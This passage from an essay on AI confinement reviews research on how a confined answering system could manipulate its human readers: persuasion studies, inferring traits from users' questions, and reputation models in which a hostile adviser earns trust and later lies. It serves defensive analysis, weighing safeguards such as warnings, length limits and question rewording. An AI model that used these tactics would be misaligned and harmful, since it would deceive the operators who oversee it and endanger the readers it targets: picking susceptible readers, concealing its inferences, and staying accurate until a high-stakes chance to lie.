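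*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) is the nearest test of such a vague warning. In the study, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic misconception, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves, with a version of ChatGPT that argued for the view of most economists. Before the conversation, some people read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources on the political side opposed to their own. A stronger version of this warning added a picture of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the opposing party. Another group read only that AI models can be biased, in no particular direction, and that AI companies try to correct this.

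The stronger partisan warning reduced persuasion by 28% and the milder one by 23%, compared with a group that saw no warning. People who got the general message changed their minds significantly more than people who got either partisan warning. Naming the direction of the bias therefore seems to matter, perhaps because people then know what to resist. But the general message was also milder, since it reassured people that companies were working on the problem and warned of bias rather than manipulation. A blunt warning about manipulation might work better than the general message even if it named no direction.

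A vague warning would still have a drawback that a specific one avoids. Suppose a system manipulates its reader in one answer out of 1,000, and a vague warning makes her half as likely to act on any answer. If she would otherwise have acted on all of them, she now ignores about 500 sound answers and still has an even chance of acting on the manipulative one. She will probably not keep this up for long, and the system's operators would not want her to, because they built it for its answers.

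Operators can warn readers about some specific dangers. If training rewarded the system for answers that people liked, operators can tell readers to be most suspicious of advice they were hoping to hear. They can also list actions that would help a system with almost any aim, such as connecting it to a network or running its code on an outside computer, and tell readers to treat any answer that leads towards one of these as possible manipulation. Nobody needs to know the system's motive to give these warnings. Like training readers never to connect the system to a network, the warnings would help against a plea for access but not against a hidden flaw in a vaccine design.

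Even a disclosure that states the chatbot's goal leaves much of the effect in place. People who knew exactly what that goal was still moved 6.3 points towards it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an unwarned reader would give in to one attempt in ten and a warned reader to one in twenty. If the system makes 20 independent attempts and the operators notice none, the warning lowers the chance that at least one succeeds only from 88% to 64%.

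An average shift in opinion is a poor measure of whether someone will take a decisive step, so the true reduction could be larger or smaller than half. In the experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, 34.4% of people who had strongly held a misconception abandoned it completely if they saw no warning, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the stronger partisan warning. That drop of more than a third is somewhat larger than the 28% fall in the average shift in opinion. If this pattern holds for harmful requests, warnings would be slightly more useful than the averages suggest, but nobody knows whether it does, because none of these experiments asked people to break a rule.

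The protection could weaken over time. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge that people may get used to a disclosure, and their participants saw it in only one conversation. A reader who sees the same banner every working day for a year may stop noticing it long before the system writes anything harmful.

Readers also need to know enough about a subject to argue with an answer. Most adults can think of an objection to a policy on rent or taxes, but a biologist reading a design beyond her expertise may look hard for a flaw and find none. A very capable system could also answer any objection she did raise. Operators could still require readers to write down the best case against an answer before acting on it, without showing that case to the system, rather than hope that a warning will prompt them to argue. This would not depend on knowing the system's goals, but no experiment described here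 has tested it.

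## How persuasive AI is in text, and how much comes from speed and patience

Asking readers to argue against an answer protects them less if the system argues much better than they do. The best evidence that AI already out-argues trained humans in writing comes from Hackenburg and colleagues, whose four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They also investigated where the advantage comes from, which matters for confinement because operators can slow a system down and shorten its answers much more easily than they can make it less clever.

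### Laypeople, debaters and canvassers

In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. They discussed it with either a person or one of several leading AI models instructed to persuade by giving information. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. The table shows the shifts in agreement relative to that group.

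| Human persuaders | Background and preparation | Shift they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Top performers among 1,154 people in a four-round tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | At least the semi-finals of a major international competition; about eight paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

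The best humans in each trained or selected group won up to £1,000, and the debaters chose the ten issues themselves. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a real £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that used to raise funds for the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

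These results support part of the compensation premise, since they show that a machine can beat skilled people when both have only text. But the humans could not paste in prepared passages or type while waiting for a reply, and the canvassers could not use their voices or smile. The results therefore don't show how AI would compare with a fraudster on the telephone.

### Holding the AI to human speed

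The AI models wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the human debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. To see how much this difference mattered, the researchers tried improving the humans and then handicapping the AI models.

Forty-three of the debaters were invited back for eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved people, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Their messages became 19% longer and they used 54% more factual claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could be chance. The AI's lead over debaters, measured within each experiment, was 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after it.

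When the researchers limited the AI to about 55 words per reply and added a 92-second delay, it no longer outperformed the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of about 1.7 either way. The limits reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, from roughly 14, so it kept about 70%. Operators should not expect such limits to make a system harmless, because the limited AI still matched some of the best debaters in the world, who had prepared for weeks.

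Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI won by making more checkable claims. It made about 37 per conversation when unrestricted and about 12 under the limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of *accurate* claims accounted for only 75%, which suggests that a false claim persuades about as well as a true one.

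Participants could barely tell which persuaders were less accurate. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and participants' sense that their partner had lied was 0.05, where 0 means no relation. AISI's earlier finding that more persuasive models make more errors is therefore less reassuring, except for readers who check the text afterwards.

The number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Judging by the coaching figures, debaters made about three claims per conversation before coaching and fewer than five afterwards. The restricted AI made more than twice as many as the coached debaters and did no better, so either the debaters had some other strength or each of the AI's claims must have been less persuasive. The test also changed length and delay together, so it can't show which mattered more. Delay may have helped by giving people time to think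 of objections.

Another experiment seems to contradict the idea that length matters. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, had an AI argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed. Telling the AI to be brief roughly halved the length of its replies without making them substantially less persuasive, and a single tailored message worked about as well as a conversation. The only instruction that made a large difference was to avoid facts and arguments.

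The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Halving a reply is a much milder restriction than cutting it from 294 words to 55. Costello and colleagues also chose their sample size to detect a loss of half the effect, so they could easily have missed a 30% loss like the one that limits on length and speed caused in the policy debates. Both experiments suggest that facts and arguments are the main source of persuasion.

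Evidence on whether a live exchange makes AI more persuasive is also mixed. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that AI conversations were 41–52% more persuasive than a fixed AI message, though personalising the messages added little, as Simon notes. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no clear advantage for conversation over a single generic message. Allowing readers only one answer per question might therefore reduce the system's persuasiveness a good deal or hardly at all.

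### How quickly the effect fades

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

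Most of the fading in the persuasive effect seems to happen early. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after one month. A waiting period before a reader may act would give the effect time to fade, but only a small part of the fading would probably happen within a few days.

The reader will also return to the terminal the next day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each conversation moves her by 10 points and 40% of any movement survives a month. If the system raises the same matter once a month, the total movement approaches 10 / (1 − 0.4), or about 17 points. If it does so every week, the total approaches 49. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

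### Returning to the matter for weeks

Patience here means being able to return to a subject over weeks without getting tired or irritated. It is a separate advantage from volume, since a patient system could write just one short sentence a day. It also differs from stamina over an afternoon, which people seem to have enough of. The human persuaders in the policy experiments often held several conversations in a row without their results getting worse.

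Few experiments test how patience affects persuasion over longer periods. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) points out that participants in persuasion studies are often using the AI for the first time, with no chance to learn what it is like. Studies that involve repetition each cover only part of the question.

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tested repeated persuasion attempts within one sitting. People answered ten quiz questions for money while a partner argued for one of two answers, sometimes the wrong one. The partner was either a person paid for success or the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On the first question, people followed Claude's advice about 13 percentage points more often than the human's. That lead shrank by about one point with each further question,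 while the rate at which people followed the human persuaders' advice stayed steady.

Claude became less persuasive mainly when it argued for wrong answers. When a participant stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they later followed its advice 60.5% of the time, compared with 72.6% otherwise. Human persuaders did not lose participants' trust in this way.

This is encouraging for confinement because it suggests that repeated attempts at deception can make people lose trust in a machine faster than in a person. But the partner argued for the wrong answer about half the time, on questions where people often knew it was wrong. If a system misled its reader once in a thousand answers, on a subject she could not judge, she would have little chance to learn to distrust it.

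*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing patience over weeks. Each participant, an Italian adult, debated one topic, such as climate change, with the same AI model once a week for four weeks. The models kept each reply to about 100 words. Participants reported after every session how far the conversation had changed their opinion, but the paper doesn't analyse whether the changes accumulated. Of 2,644 people who registered, 814 completed all four conversations. A machine's patience does little when people can leave, as most of these did, but someone whose job is to consult the system can't leave so easily.

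The largest of these studies measured attachment instead of persuasion. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) assigned 2,028 UK adults to talk to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some versions of the AI were warm and sought a relationship, and others were cold and formal. At first, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 0–100 scale. By the twentieth conversation the difference had fallen to 4 points, partly because people had grown to like the cold versions more.

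Attachment, by contrast, grew. People became sadder each week about their conversations ending, especially with the warm versions, although much of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose access. After four weeks, users of the warm versions were about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI is conscious than users of the cold ones. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this belief.

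So repeated conversations can have effects that a single conversation does not. Kirk and colleagues did not ask anyone to do something for the AI, and a reader who thinks the system is conscious might still refuse to connect it to a network. But a reader who has come to see it as a friend may find its requests harder to refuse. Operators could give the system a cold style to reduce this risk, although readers may warm to it anyway.

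When the aim is to change behaviour, more weeks seem to bring only modest gains. *The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change*, a review, describes a chatbot programme for middle-aged and older adults in which physical activity improved by 0.32 standard deviations after six weeks and 0.39 after twelve. The participants presumably wanted to become healthier, so the programme shows little about wearing down someone who has refused. Romance scams are still better evidence that patience over weeks can work, at least when the scammer uses a false identity.

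### From an opinion to a broken rule

Changing someone's mind about a policy is very different from getting a trained reader to break a rule. The participants in the policy experiments were paid strangers who lost nothing by changing their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues also did not tell people whether they were talking to a person or an AI. This last difference may matter least, since labelling a factual argument as AI-generated has rarely weakened it.

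The same shift in opinion can be harmless in one reader and decisive in another. Suppose a reader rates the idea of connecting the system to a network at 5 out of 100 and would do it only if her rating passed 50. A shift of 13 points takes her to 18, so she still wouldn't connect it. The same shift would take a colleague with the same threshold from 40 to 53, which is enough. The operators' main concern should be whether they employ anyone who starts that close to the threshold.

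Some evidence suggests that people's actions and opinions respond to different pressures. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models try to persuade UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. But the versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was close to zero.

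The second experiment compared eight strategies. Giving people information about the issue was among the best at changing opinions and the worst at getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Combining all the strategies, including emotional appeals and small steps towards commitment, raised signing by 23.7 points. The conversations changed opinions mainly among people who did not already support the cause, but got signatures mainly from existing supporters.

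This finding is good news for a reader who firmly believes in the rule against network access, since she is nothing like a supporter who hasn't got round to signing, but a reader who privately thinks the rule excessive is much closer to that supporter. The finding also limits what operators can expect from shorter answers. If facts don't move people to act, a system restricted to a few words could still encourage someone already inclined to act. Nobody has tested this directly, because the AI in the donation experiment had no limits on length or speed.

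Training can make people harder to persuade. *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) summarises decades of research in which weakly held attitudes shifted easily, while beliefs tied to morality or identity were much harder to change. Operators might therefore teach the rule as part of being a competent professional. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested an exercise in which people played the part of an AI model in training. The exercise cut the odds that an AI would later persuade them by 42%. If half of the untrained people had given in, about 37% of the trained ones would have. The result only just reached statistical significance, and the requests did not involve breaking a professional rule.

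The opinion experiments are a better guide to harm that breaks no rule, such as using a flawed vaccine design. To cause such harm, the system would mostly need to change people's opinions, which large numbers of facts seem to do.

### Limits on length and pace

The length and speed of a machine's replies are easier to restrict than its other advantages over a human persuader. Ordinary software can delay a reply by two minutes or cut it off after 50 words, but operators can't remove a system's knowledge without losing much of what they built it for.

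The limit should be in that software, not in the system's instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models followed word-count instructions only loosely. Some regularly wrote too much and others too little. They therefore reset each model's target every day to correct the running average. For example, if the goal was 51 words and the first half of the messages had averaged 61, the target for the second half would be 41. This was good enough for an experiment about averages, but individual messages could still run long.

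Readers can also easily get around a limit on each reply by accident. A reader who asks five follow-up questions and gets 50 words each time has received 300 words in total, about as many as the unrestricted AI wrote in one reply. A daily limit would be harder to get around, and operators could base it on how much readers have time to check. At 37 claims in 14 minutes, a new claim arrives about every 23 seconds. If each claim takes five minutes to verify, checking the whole conversation takes about three hours, compared with one hour for a conversation with 12 claims.

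Delaying answers causes the operators few problems unless an answer is urgent. Limiting their length causes more, because a proof or an engineering design may need thousands of words. Operators could allow long output where a program or an independent expert will check it, and keep strict limits on advice and argument. A design can still hide a flaw, so these limits would mainly reduce the system's ability to persuade a reader to trust it.

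None of these limits addresses the system's patience. A system restricted to 50 words a day can still return to the same subject for a year. Resetting it after each question would erase its memory of earlier attempts, but the reader would still remember them, and her next question might reveal how far she has already been persuaded. Operators could instead rotate readers so that no one reads the same argument for long, but this would expose more people to the system.

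## What questions reveal about the person who asks them

A reader's next question can reveal how far an earlier answer persuaded her. A year of questions might also show the system what she knows, what worries her and which safety rules annoy her.

Armstrong expects the system to find each reader's weaknesses and use them. He is claiming both that the system can infer a reader's traits from what she writes and that knowing those traits makes it more persuasive. Current AI already infers some traits well, but experiments have produced conflicting results on how much this knowledge helps it persuade.

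### How a question carries information

Wording is an obvious clue to who is asking. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who complained online about waiting for a "hook turn" at a junction. GPT-4 inferred that the writer lived in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre.

Topics are informative too, since a person who asks about school places probably has a child. Spelling mistakes can hint at a writer's first language. Mistakes about the subject would be more useful to a deceptive system. A biologist whose question confuses two kinds of protein has shown which flaws in a design she might miss. If the system can see a clock, a run of questions at two in the morning suggests a deadline or a bad night. Operators can hide the clock, but readers can still reveal a deadline by writing "I need this by Friday".

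Fraudsters need facts like these too, and often have to ask for them. The caller in the bank fraud could have asked the woman how much she had in her account, but she might have wondered why her own bank didn't know. Readers of an answering system volunteer this information because a more detailed question usually gets a better answer.

A chatbot can also learn about users by asking them questions. Staab and colleagues describe one with a public task, such as helping with travel plans, and a hidden task of learning private facts about the user. After each reply, it makes a guess that the user doesn't see, then asks a harmless-looking question to narrow it down. This method worked in a simulation. Operators could forbid an answering system to ask questions, but a vague answer might still lead the reader to reveal the same details in a follow-up.

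### From forum posts to chat histories

In their main experiment, Staab and colleagues tested nine language models on 520 public Reddit profiles. The models tried to infer eight traits, including age, income, place of birth and relationship status, from each person's comments. The best model was right about 85% of the time on its first guess and about 95% of the time within three guesses. The models cost roughly a hundredth of what human labour would have.

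The researchers established the correct answers by reading the profiles themselves, and they recorded only 1,184 of a possible 4,160, so the 85% figure doesn't mean that a model could discover 85% of a stranger's traits. They also chose forums where people were likely to mention such things. Their test therefore covered traits that a careful human could often infer too, and the models' clearest advantages were speed and low cost.

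Personality is less visible than age or income. *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026) summarises early work by Peters and Matz, who found that language models could predict personality from social media posts about as accurately as specialised models. This comparison does not show how accurate either kind of model was.

Questions put to a machine differ from forum posts. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected complete ChatGPT histories from people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. About a third of the 1.24 million messages contained personal information, most often about work, education and habits. Nearly 12% of those personal messages concerned the writer's mood, personality or state of mind. People asking technical questions at work would presumably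 reveal more about their jobs and less about their moods.

The researchers then removed messages in which people stated their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They used Llama 3.3, an openly available language model, to infer the country, gender and age group of 1,057 people from their remaining messages. The table gives F1 scores, which combine how often the model's guesses are right with the share of each group's members it identifies. A perfect score is 1.

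| Trait | Language model | Simpler statistical model | Always guessing the commonest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.86 | 0.52 | 0.26 |
| Gender | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Age group | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

The language model guessed country very well, partly because it could identify Brazilians by their Portuguese, but it barely beat the simpler model on age. Its explanations often relied on stereotypes, treating technical questions as a sign of a man and fluent English as a sign of an American. It mistook nearly half the women for men and put none of the 59 people aged 45 or over in the right age group. The model would be most likely to misjudge women and older people doing technical work, who might well be among an answering system's readers. A superhuman system would presumably make fewer such mistakes.

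Traits that might matter more to a persuader were harder to infer. When Zaman and Garimella tested the model on 212 of the Indian participants, it scored 0.78 on education but only 0.56 on income and 0.52 on voting preference.

A guess that someone has a trait is less reliable when the trait is rarer in the group. In a group that was about one-third women, the model was right 76% of the time when it guessed that someone was a woman. Its results imply that it made this guess for half of the women and about 8% of the men. In a research team with one woman in ten, the same error rates would make the guess right only about 40% of the time.

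Text can also reveal a person's identity. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) found 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They removed the identifying details and gave a summary of each person to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent identified 226 of them and named the wrong person 25 times. This cost $1 to $4 per profile. These users had not been hiding, which made them easier to find than most. The researchers also tested the agent on 33 scientists whom an AI had interviewed about their work. The researchers judged that it identified nine correctly and two wrongly, and it did not name the rest.

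A confined system couldn't search the web, but it might identify a scientist whose papers were in its training data. It would also have fewer people to choose from. Lermen and colleagues point out that a match is harder to find among more candidates, and that a guess is probably wrong if the person is unlikely to be among them. A system with data showing that it has eight readers has a much easier task than an agent searching the whole internet.

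### Adding up weak clues

Most clues are weak individually, but a system can combine many of them. A clue's *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the clue is if the reader has a trait than if she does not. Suppose readers who think the safety rules are excessive are twice as likely as other readers to complain about paperwork. A complaint about paperwork then has a likelihood ratio of 2.

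Before any clues, the odds that a given reader holds this view are 1 to 9. Each independent clue with a likelihood ratio of 2 doubles them, so six clues give:

(1/9) × 2⁶ = 64/9

Odds of 64 to 9 correspond to a probability of 64/73, or about 88%.

The calculation works only if the clues are independent once we know whether the reader has the trait. Three complaints in one week about the same delayed form are not independent, and the second and third add almost nothing to the first. If the six clues contain only as much information as two independent ones, the odds are 4 to 9 and the probability is 31%. If all six have a single cause, the probability is 18%.

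A system that ignored the overlap would be 88% confident when it should be 31% confident. This overconfidence could help the operators, because the system might approach a reader who would report it. A very capable system would probably avoid counting one bad week as six separate pieces of evidence.

The starting probability matters just as much. If only one reader in a thousand thought the rules excessive, six independent clues that a particular reader thought so would raise the probability to only 6%. Operators who screen out such people therefore leave fewer readers who are inclined to give in, and make those who remain harder for the system to identify.

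### Whether the knowledge helps

Knowing a person's traits helps a persuader choose words only if different words work better on different people. The largest experiment suggests that such differences matter little for political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, more than 42,000 people in the UK discussed political issues with 19 language models, and their opinions moved by about 10 points out of 100. Simon notes that tailoring the answers to people's attitudes and demographics added little to that effect.

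Other results favour personalisation. TechRadar's *Le pedí a ChatGPT que me hiciera cambiar de opinión sobre algo* mentions a 2025 study in which, in 64% of cases, personalised AI messages were more persuasive than human messages or AI messages without personalisation. The article doesn't name the study, but it is probably the one in which Salvi and colleagues had GPT-4 debate people, with and without personal data about them. The 64% figure doesn't show how far anyone's opinion moved, so it can't be compared directly with a shift in points.

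Beppe Grillo's blog describes an experiment, published in *Scientific Reports* in 2026, in which a chatbot recommended the same service to everyone but varied the moral language. People who got language closer to their own values were more likely to accept the recommendation and more willing to pay. They also felt that the system understood them better. The effect was strongest among people with firm political convictions. The blog gives no figures, so the effect could be small.

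Matching messages to personality has worked less reliably. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (Xu, Zhou and Zhao, 2026) reports three studies with 618 people in total. The first found only limited and inconsistent benefits, and the researchers then examined how the product or action a message recommends affects the result.

The studies may disagree partly because they used different comparisons. According to the blog, the moral-values experiment compared well-matched messages with badly matched ones. Suppose a neutral message, which doesn't mention values, would convince 50 people in 100, a well-matched one 52 and a badly matched one 42. The experiment would show a gap of 10, although the well-matched message convinced only 2 more people than the neutral one.

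In the political conversations, by contrast, a profile of the person's age and existing attitudes may have added little, because even a model without one could read what she wrote and answer her objections. If so, the experiment measured what a profile adds to a conversation but not the benefit of what the conversation itself revealed. This can't be the whole explanation, because personal data seems to have helped GPT-4 in debates, where it could also read its opponent's replies.

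The outcomes differed too. Facts about public sector pay are much the same for everyone, whereas the choice of a service depends partly on what the buyer values. An answering system's readers could encounter both kinds of persuasion. A technical argument for a flawed design is more like the political conversations, and knowing the reader's values would probably add little to it. A plea to release the system out of compassion is more like the recommendation, and a system that knew the reader's values could choose an appeal to suit them.

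### A detailed picture of one person

Most of this tailoring used broad categories that millions of people share, such as demographics, personality types or moral values. After a year of questions, a system might know that the person asking them is in debt, or that her brother has the disease her project is meant to cure. Experiments with broad categories are weak evidence about what a system could do with facts like these.

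A person's questions are weak evidence that the facts they reveal about her would be enough to change what she does. A system could predict her behavior without being able to change it. For example, a perfect model of an incorruptible reader would only predict that she will refuse.

Knowledge about readers may help a system more in choosing a target than in choosing its words. The models that Williams and colleagues trained, for example, saved their harmful advice for the few simulated users who rewarded it. Suppose that one reader in ten is susceptible and would give in to a request 50% of the time, while the others would give in 1% of the time. A system that tried once on a random reader would succeed about 6% of the time. If it waited for a reader it had good reason to be 88% sure was susceptible, it would succeed about 44% of the time. If its clues justified only 31% confidence, it would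 succeed about 16% of the time. The request could be worded identically in all three cases.

An experiment that has AI try to persuade every participant and then averages the results cannot detect the benefit of choosing whom to ask and when. A more relevant experiment would let one system read months of each person's questions, then choose whom to ask to break a harmless rule, and when. A second system would make the same number of attempts without having read anything. The difference between their success rates would measure how much reading the questions helped, including by showing the system when not to ask.

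### Telling the system less

Operators control what reaches the system, so they can limit how much it learns about its readers, but removing names is not enough. Staab and colleagues found that models could still infer age and location from text cleaned by anonymising software, because local phrases and context remained. Zaman and Garimella used histories with explicit self-descriptions removed, and the model still inferred most people's countries.

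Rewording a question removes more clues about the person asking. Suppose a reader writes, "My supervisor wants this by Friday, so can I skip the second purification and still get a usable sample?" A colleague could submit it as "How does omitting the second purification affect the sample?" This removes her deadline, her supervisor and her writing style, but still shows that someone may want to skip a step. If rewording removed four of the six clues in the earlier example, the other two would support a probability of 31% instead of 88%.

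None of the studies described here tested rewording, so nobody knows how many clues it would remove in practice. Rewording could also remove a detail that the right answer depends on. A language model could do the rewording more cheaply than a colleague, but operators shouldn't use a copy of the system they distrust, because the copy would see the original text.

Clearing the system's memory after each question would stop it from combining clues from different days. This would hide a person's age group better than their country or gender. When the model in Zaman and Garimella's test reached a stable, correct answer, it typically needed only the first 5% of a person's history for country or gender, but 70% for age group. Even 5% of a long history can be dozens of messages, so a single question should reveal less.

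Readers could undo the reset by pasting old answers and notes into a new question. Developers could also undo it by training the system on stored transcripts, which would let it learn about readers from the whole record. To prevent that, developers would have to keep readers' questions out of later training or train only on the reworded versions.

If the system does keep its memory, operators could put all the readers' questions into one queue without names. A capable system might still tell the readers apart. Lermen and colleagues split Reddit users' histories into earlier and later parts, and language models could match some of the later parts to the earlier ones. Matching would be easier with only a handful of possible readers, so the questions in a shared queue would also need rewording.

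Hiding details about the reader does little harm to an answer about metal fatigue, but it does much more harm when she asks about her own health or a quarrel with her manager, because a good answer then depends on the details that expose her. Operators could forbid such questions, since readers can take them to a doctor or a friend.

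## Trust earned by a record of correct answers

Rewording questions limits what the system learns about its readers, but over months the readers still see which of its answers turn out to be right. If nearly all of them are, the readers will probably come to trust it.

Fraudsters seldom earn trust through a record of correct answers. The caller in the bank fraud relied on the bank's reputation, and the woman could have exposed him by calling the number on her card. An answering system earns its own reputation, which grows when readers check its answers and find them correct. The comparison with fraud understates the danger here, because the habit of checking that protects people from fraudsters could make readers trust a hostile system more.

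A long record of correct answers is good evidence of competence but much weaker evidence of an incentive to be honest, because an adviser who plans to betray his client later also needs to be right until then.

### What correct answers prove

Suppose readers think there is a 20% chance that the system is hostile, meaning that it would mislead them if this served its aims. The odds of hostility are then 1 to 4. Each correct answer multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, so after *n* correct answers they are:

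(1/4) × (*h*/*a*)ⁿ

Here *h* is the chance that a hostile system answers a checkable question correctly, and *a* is the chance that an honest one does. If the two are equal, *h*/*a* is 1, and even a thousand correct answers leave the probability that the system is hostile at 20%. If *h* is 98% and *a* is 99%, a hundred correct answers multiply the odds of hostility by 0.36 and lower the probability to about 8%.

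That reassurance is fragile. An honest system that is right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of answering a hundred questions without a mistake. Each wrong answer doubles the odds of hostility, since the hostile system makes twice as many errors, so 99 correct answers and one wrong one leave the probability of hostility at about 15%. If a hostile system took more care than an honest one and never got a checkable question wrong, a hundred correct answers would raise that probability to 41%.

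Nobody can measure *h* without a system they know to be hostile. *h* would be low for a clumsy system, or for one whose aims required frequent lies. But a capable system that could tell which answers its readers could check would have good reason to get those right. A long record of correct answers therefore makes a clumsy or impatient deceiver unlikely, but does little to rule out a patient one.

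Readers who remain suspicious can still use the answers, provided they consider whose interests each answer serves. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, models an adviser who may secretly favour one decision whatever the facts. Suppose that a question has two equally likely answers, that an unbiased adviser is right 99% of the time, and that a biased one always gives the answer it favours. A reader can then be 99% confident in an answer that goes against the suspected bias. For an answer that fits it, her confidence should be:

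(1 − *λ* + *λγ*) / (2 − *λ*)

In this formula, *λ* is the probability that the adviser is unbiased and *γ* is an unbiased adviser's accuracy. With a 20% chance of bias the result is 83%, and with an 8% chance it is 92%. For an answering system, the suspect answers are those that would give it more access or freedom, and readers should believe them less readily than the rest, even if its record is excellent.

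Suspicion can also lead an honest adviser to withhold the truth, which is Morris's main concern. He imagines a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, policy makers may take her for a racist and discount her later advice, so she may recommend the policy against her own judgment. Similarly, an honest answering system that wanted its readers to keep listening might hold back a correct finding that some safety rule does more harm than good, because a hostile system would make the same claim. In Morris's model, an adviser who worries enough about being distrusted conveys no information.

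### When a hostile adviser starts to lie

In *A Theory of Credibility*, Sobel (1985) analysed how to decide whether to trust someone whose motives are uncertain. In his models, only actions can show reliability, so people benefit from building a reputation by consistently giving accurate and valuable information. In some situations, they then benefit from exploiting that reputation. Morris summarises the result as showing that an adviser with opposed interests sometimes tells the truth to build its reputation and sometimes exploits that reputation by lying.

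In simplified form, a hostile adviser lies when:

*G* > *d* × *V*

*G* is how much more the adviser gains from a lie that readers believe than from the truth, *d* is the chance that readers discover the lie, and *V* is the value to the adviser of remaining trusted. If readers always discover the lie, *d* is 1, and the adviser tells the truth until *G* exceeds *V*.

Suppose remaining trusted is worth 100 to an adviser. If it were certain that a lie would be discovered, it would lie for a gain of 150 but not for a gain of 5. If readers discovered only 2% of its lies, it would lie for any gain above 2. Even an adviser willing to lie would therefore answer everyday, checkable questions accurately for years. The danger is concentrated in questions that are rare, important and hard to check. An adviser gains more by lying about important questions, and its lies are less likely to be discovered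 when the answers are hard to check. When such questions are rare, an adviser that passes up one chance to lie may wait a long time for another, so it has less reason to save its reputation. The record also contains the least evidence about these questions.

Trust is worth less to an adviser when the relationship is about to end. In the last period of Morris's model, the adviser no longer has a reason to protect its reputation and simply pursues its aim. If a hostile system were honest only because it feared losing trust, operators would remove that restraint by telling it that they would replace it next month.

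Operators will probably start with minor questions and move to major ones as their confidence grows. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) analyses a relationship of this kind, except that the adviser is suspicious of the recipient. In one example, the adviser begins 90% sure that the recipient is biased, and the stakes quadruple from each round to the next over ten rounds.

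A biased party behaves perfectly for the first six rounds, so good behaviour in those rounds is no evidence of good intentions, and the chance that a party is biased stays at 90%. In the last four rounds a biased party sometimes betrays, so a party that keeps behaving well earns a better reputation. Even so, the chance that such a party is biased is still 50% before the final round, which carries about three-quarters of the total stake.

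This result should be applied cautiously when the adviser is the suspect, but the same incentives seem likely to apply. Gradual promotion could get years of useful work out of a hostile system and might expose some of these systems early. But those that went undetected would face the largest decision when their reputation was at its best.

Spies have long faced the same question of timing. An intelligence service may pass true secrets to an enemy through a double agent so that the enemy will trust him. In *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979), Axelrod asks when a government should risk such an agent, or a code it has cracked, and when it should save them for a more important event. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) note that in models of reputation, a player typically builds trust first and then destroys it by exploiting it. In their own model, a spy leaves secret information unused for a while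 to seem ignorant, so that the target acts more openly. An answering system could similarly conceal how much it had worked out about its readers.

Madoff's investment fraud shows how long people can trust a record. For years his clients received statements showing steady gains, and those who asked for their money got it. The payments did not prove that he had made the trades he reported, and he was in fact paying with other clients' deposits. His debts increasingly exceeded his assets, and the fraud collapsed in 2008 when too many clients wanted their money back. A system that answers correctly builds up no such debt. If it were hostile, it could therefore wait indefinitely before doing harm, and auditors would find nothing wrong with its past work.

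### Chess with an adviser who may want you to lose

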